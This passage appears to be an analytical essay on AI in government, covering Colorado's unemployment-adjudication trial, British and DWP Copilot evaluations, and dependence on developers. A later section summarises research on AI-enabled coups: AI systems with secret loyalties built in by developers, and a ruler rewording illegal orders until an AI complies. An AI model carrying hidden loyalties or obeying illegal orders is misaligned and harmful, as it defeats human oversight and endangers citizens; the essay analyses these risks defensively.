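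Public bodies also have complements to AI that no firm can buy, even one with a much better model. Colorado's labour department has records of more than 3.3 million issues about how people's jobs ended, all from unemployment claims made since the start of 2022. These records contain over 486 million pieces of information, such as a question and its answer. The department also has the legal authority to decide who gets unemployment benefits.

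The law often fixes an agency's tasks, which limits what it can do with its gains from AI. Suppose AI cuts the cost of running a benefits office from $100 million to $80 million. A firm that saved the same $20 million could spend it on its next product or on entering another industry. The benefits office can't start selling insurance, and the finance ministry will probably take the money back. Returns therefore compound less easily in one agency than in a firm, although a government could reinvest the savings elsewhere.

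### What reusable AI could add

AI could apply the best caseworker's judgement to every file. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a year, and its best caseworker gets 95% right while the average caseworker gets 85% right. If every decision were as good as the best caseworker's, mistakes would fall from 1,500 to 500 a year. Some agencies seem to have plenty of room to improve. Magesh and colleagues cite a finding that 44% of refusals of food stamps, the American food benefit, are incorrect.

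The office first has to know who its best caseworker is. Colorado's managers chose some of their most experienced staff as models for an AI, but the most experienced staff may not be the most accurate. An AI can also learn bad habits from old files. *Context Engineering*, an essay by cpwalker, who builds legal AI systems, describes a start-up that accepted risky contracts for three years to grow. An AI trained on those contracts would treat their terms as normal unless someone who knew the history corrected it. Colorado's researchers avoided a similar problem by leaving out claims from the height of the pandemic. Rules and circumstances keep changing, so an agency would need its experts long after it had copied their judgement.

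A single model could also apply rules more uniformly. At present, two people in the same situation can get different decisions because different officials handle their claims. But a mistake in the model would be repeated in every similar case. In 2013 Michigan introduced a computer model to find fraudulent unemployment claims, and it led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. If someone notices the error, correcting one model should be easier than retraining hundreds of officials.

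Monitoring that once needed too many staff might become affordable. Suppose a tax authority receives 10 million returns a year and an official needs half an hour to check one. Checking them all would take more than 3,000 full-time officials, whereas an AI that costs 50 cents per return could do it for $5 million. If 1% of returns are dishonest, and the AI catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, the result is:

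| | Returns | Flagged by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Honest | 9,900,000 | 99,000 |

More than half of the people flagged are innocent. If each case takes an official five hours to investigate, the authority still needs almost 600 officials. It could skip the investigations and send out penalties automatically, but that would repeat Michigan's mistake on a larger scale.

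AI could help agencies whose pay scales are too low to keep experts. If a specialist earns $500,000 at a bank and the civil service can pay at most $150,000, the regulator will struggle to hire one. But it could rent an AI specialist for the same price the bank pays. This would shrink the bank's advantage without removing it, because the regulator would still need people who could judge the AI's advice, and the bank would be bidding for them too.

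### The British Copilot trials

The British government has run some of the largest trials of AI in offices. From October to December 2024 it gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

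The figure comes from 7,115 users' own estimates, with no comparison group. People who liked Copilot may have been more willing to answer the survey. If everyone who didn't answer saved no time, the average would be only about 9 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 licences in the trial, looked more closely at how its staff used Copilot. About 70% of its users were volunteers, and the department chose the rest at random. It asked them all to keep a diary for a week, and 32% did. They recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it.

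The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) then adjusts these savings. If people didn't use what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time they spent as a loss:

| Task | Hours saved, unadjusted | Hours saved, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
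| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment is harsh, since some of the extra tasks may have been worth doing, but it shows how much of the apparent saving can come from work that nobody needed.

The department also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 minutes for the others, and their summaries were better. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy while the others scored 5. In Excel they were both slower and worse. With so few people, differences in skill between the groups could explain much of these results.

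The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. It hadn't made productivity a key aim and collected little data on it, so the finding is only weak evidence that Copilot had no effect on it. But the finding is a good reason not to treat 26 minutes saved as 26 minutes of extra output. Some users spent the time on more valuable work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

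### A comparison with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran its Copilot trial until March 2025 and compared 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who didn't have it. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimates that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated their job satisfaction and the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

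The 19-minute figure is hard to interpret. It seems to be an average for each task rather than a total, because the savings on searching, emails and summaries were 26, 25 and 24 minutes. Saving 19 minutes on each of eight tasks would come to about two and a half hours a day, but when the department asked users directly how much time they saved, only 30% said more than an hour.

The estimate also depends heavily on how the department adjusted for people's interest in AI. Without that adjustment, the saving was 10 to 12 minutes. The department argues that AI enthusiasts would have spent longer on these tasks without Copilot, so a simple comparison understates the time Copilot saves them. This is possible, but nobody measured how long the tasks took before the trial, and managers or colleagues had nominated some of the users.

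Other government trials have similar weaknesses. In a British trial of AI coding assistants, government programmers reported saving 56 minutes a day, but the trial's own report warned of optimism bias (Civil Service World, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*). In an Australian trial of Copilot, 69% of participants said it made them faster and 61% said it improved their work, according to the government's *Productivity*. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, called for more rigorous evidence, warning that a single productivity estimate can influence decisions to spend billions (Markson, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, 2026).

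### A randomised trial in Colorado

Magesh and colleagues ran a much smaller but better-designed trial with Colorado's labour department. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends them questions. The researchers trained an AI on the files of experienced adjudicators to suggest topics and draft these questions, which is close to the idea of copying the best caseworker.

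Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims, with the AI in some weeks and without it in others. A random draw determined whether they started with or without the AI. The software timed the work, and six reviewers compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

In Colorado's trial, adjudicators with the AI finished only four seconds sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their questions were no better on average. Simple cases went slightly faster, but in complex ones editing the AI's draft took up the time it had saved. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time. Most of the other trials only surveyed staff, a method that would have made the AI look like a success in Colorado.

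In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions the department had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators in the trial may have been unusually skilled, or they may have worked more carefully because they had no backlog and knew that researchers were watching.

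AI may help weaker staff more than stronger staff. Two adjudicators had done worse than their colleagues without AI, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Both said the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts the adjudicators wrote with it. Two people are far too few to establish that AI makes decisions more consistent, but a larger trial should test whether it does.

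### Time saved and services improved

None of these trials measured whether the public got a better service. The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot only to central office staff, not to those in jobcentres. The Colorado trial used old claims, so nobody received the questions and the researchers couldn't see whether better questions led to better decisions.

Saving an adjudicator's time may do little to speed up a claim. Suppose a claim takes three weeks, nearly all of it spent waiting for a worker and an employer to reply. If AI saves the adjudicator 20 minutes, the claim still takes about three weeks. But if AI asks a question the adjudicator would have forgotten, it could avoid a second round of letters and save a week.

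When staff are the bottleneck, though, a small saving can matter a lot. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week and can decide 950, so its backlog grows by 50 a week. If each official saved 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day and spent all of that time on claims, the office could decide about 1,008 a week and the backlog would start to shrink.

These trials tested assistants, so they also provide little evidence about AI workers that could handle a whole claim. An agency with good AI workers could add capacity in a crisis without hiring and training thousands of people. Whether this helped the public would still depend on how well the AI decided claims.

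### Officials as a check on rulers

A government that needs fewer officials may also need less consent. Even dictators have relied on soldiers, police and civil servants to carry out their orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops didn't storm the Russian parliament.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him, and would then need very few human supporters. The heads of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later uses. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it for strategy, cyberattacks or weapons development. The paper argues that this could happen even in established democracies.

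An invented example shows why replacing people with copies matters. Suppose a president needs at least 80 of 100 senior officials to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 70% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that enough of them obey is under 2%. If they are 100 copies of one AI that all decide alike, it is 70%.

Real officials influence one another, so the president's chance of success with human officials would be higher than 2%. AI could also be a stronger check than people if its developer trained it to refuse illegal orders reliably. But the president could try different wordings in private until the AI agreed. Doing this with human officials would be risky, because one of them might tell a judge or a journalist.

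The argument depends on AI that can do most of the work of a state, including the use of force. An assistant that summarises meetings doesn't remove anyone's ability to refuse. But that check on government would weaken gradually as the government needed fewer people whose refusal could stop it.

### Laws, rival agencies and slow purchasing

Legal controls could preserve some of the check. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that laws in areas such as health and criminal justice may continue to require human oversight, auditable records and a way to challenge decisions. Unemployment claims already have such controls. Claimants and employers can appeal to a judge, and state and federal teams review a random sample of decisions every quarter.

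These controls are better at catching mistakes than at stopping a ruler who is willing to break the law. Human oversight can also become a formality. An official who must approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. But auditors could use AI to examine every decision instead of a sample.

A ruler would also find it harder to take control if courts, regulators and regional governments had their own AI workers. This protection is weaker if they all rent the same model, because the same hidden flaw or loyalty could affect all of them. The 12 organisations in the British trial all used one company's product, Copilot. It can open only the files that its user is allowed to open, which helps keep departments separate, but a leader who controlled those permissions could remove the barrier.

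Slow purchasing gives a government time to write rules before AI takes over much of its work. When Magesh and colleagues published their results in March 2026, the main model they used was about two years old. But delay isn't a reliable safeguard, because a leader could speed up purchases in an emergency. Delay also leaves public bodies further behind the companies they regulate.

### Depending on developers

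When a ministry rents and directs AI workers, their work adds to the ministry's ability. The developer still decides which models to offer and on what terms, and may reserve its most capable model for approved users, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

The dependence grows if the ministry lets its own staff go. If it replaced 8,000 of its 10,000 officials with rented AI workers and the developer later withdrew the model, the ministry couldn't quickly rehire the people it lost, and training new ones could take years. Magesh and colleagues mention a Californian adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years in the job.

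A government can protect itself by running open-weight models. Colorado did this because its rules required claimants' data to stay in a computing environment the department controlled. The department could keep using the model even if its developer, Meta, stopped supporting it. But it gave up the stronger models that companies offered only through their own servers. It also still relied on the cloud, so owning a copy of the model didn't make it fully independent.

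Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A second provider is useful only if it can take over the work, so the government would have to test it on real cases and keep enough experts to judge the results. Those experts would also make it harder for either provider, or the government's own leaders, to misuse the AI unnoticed.
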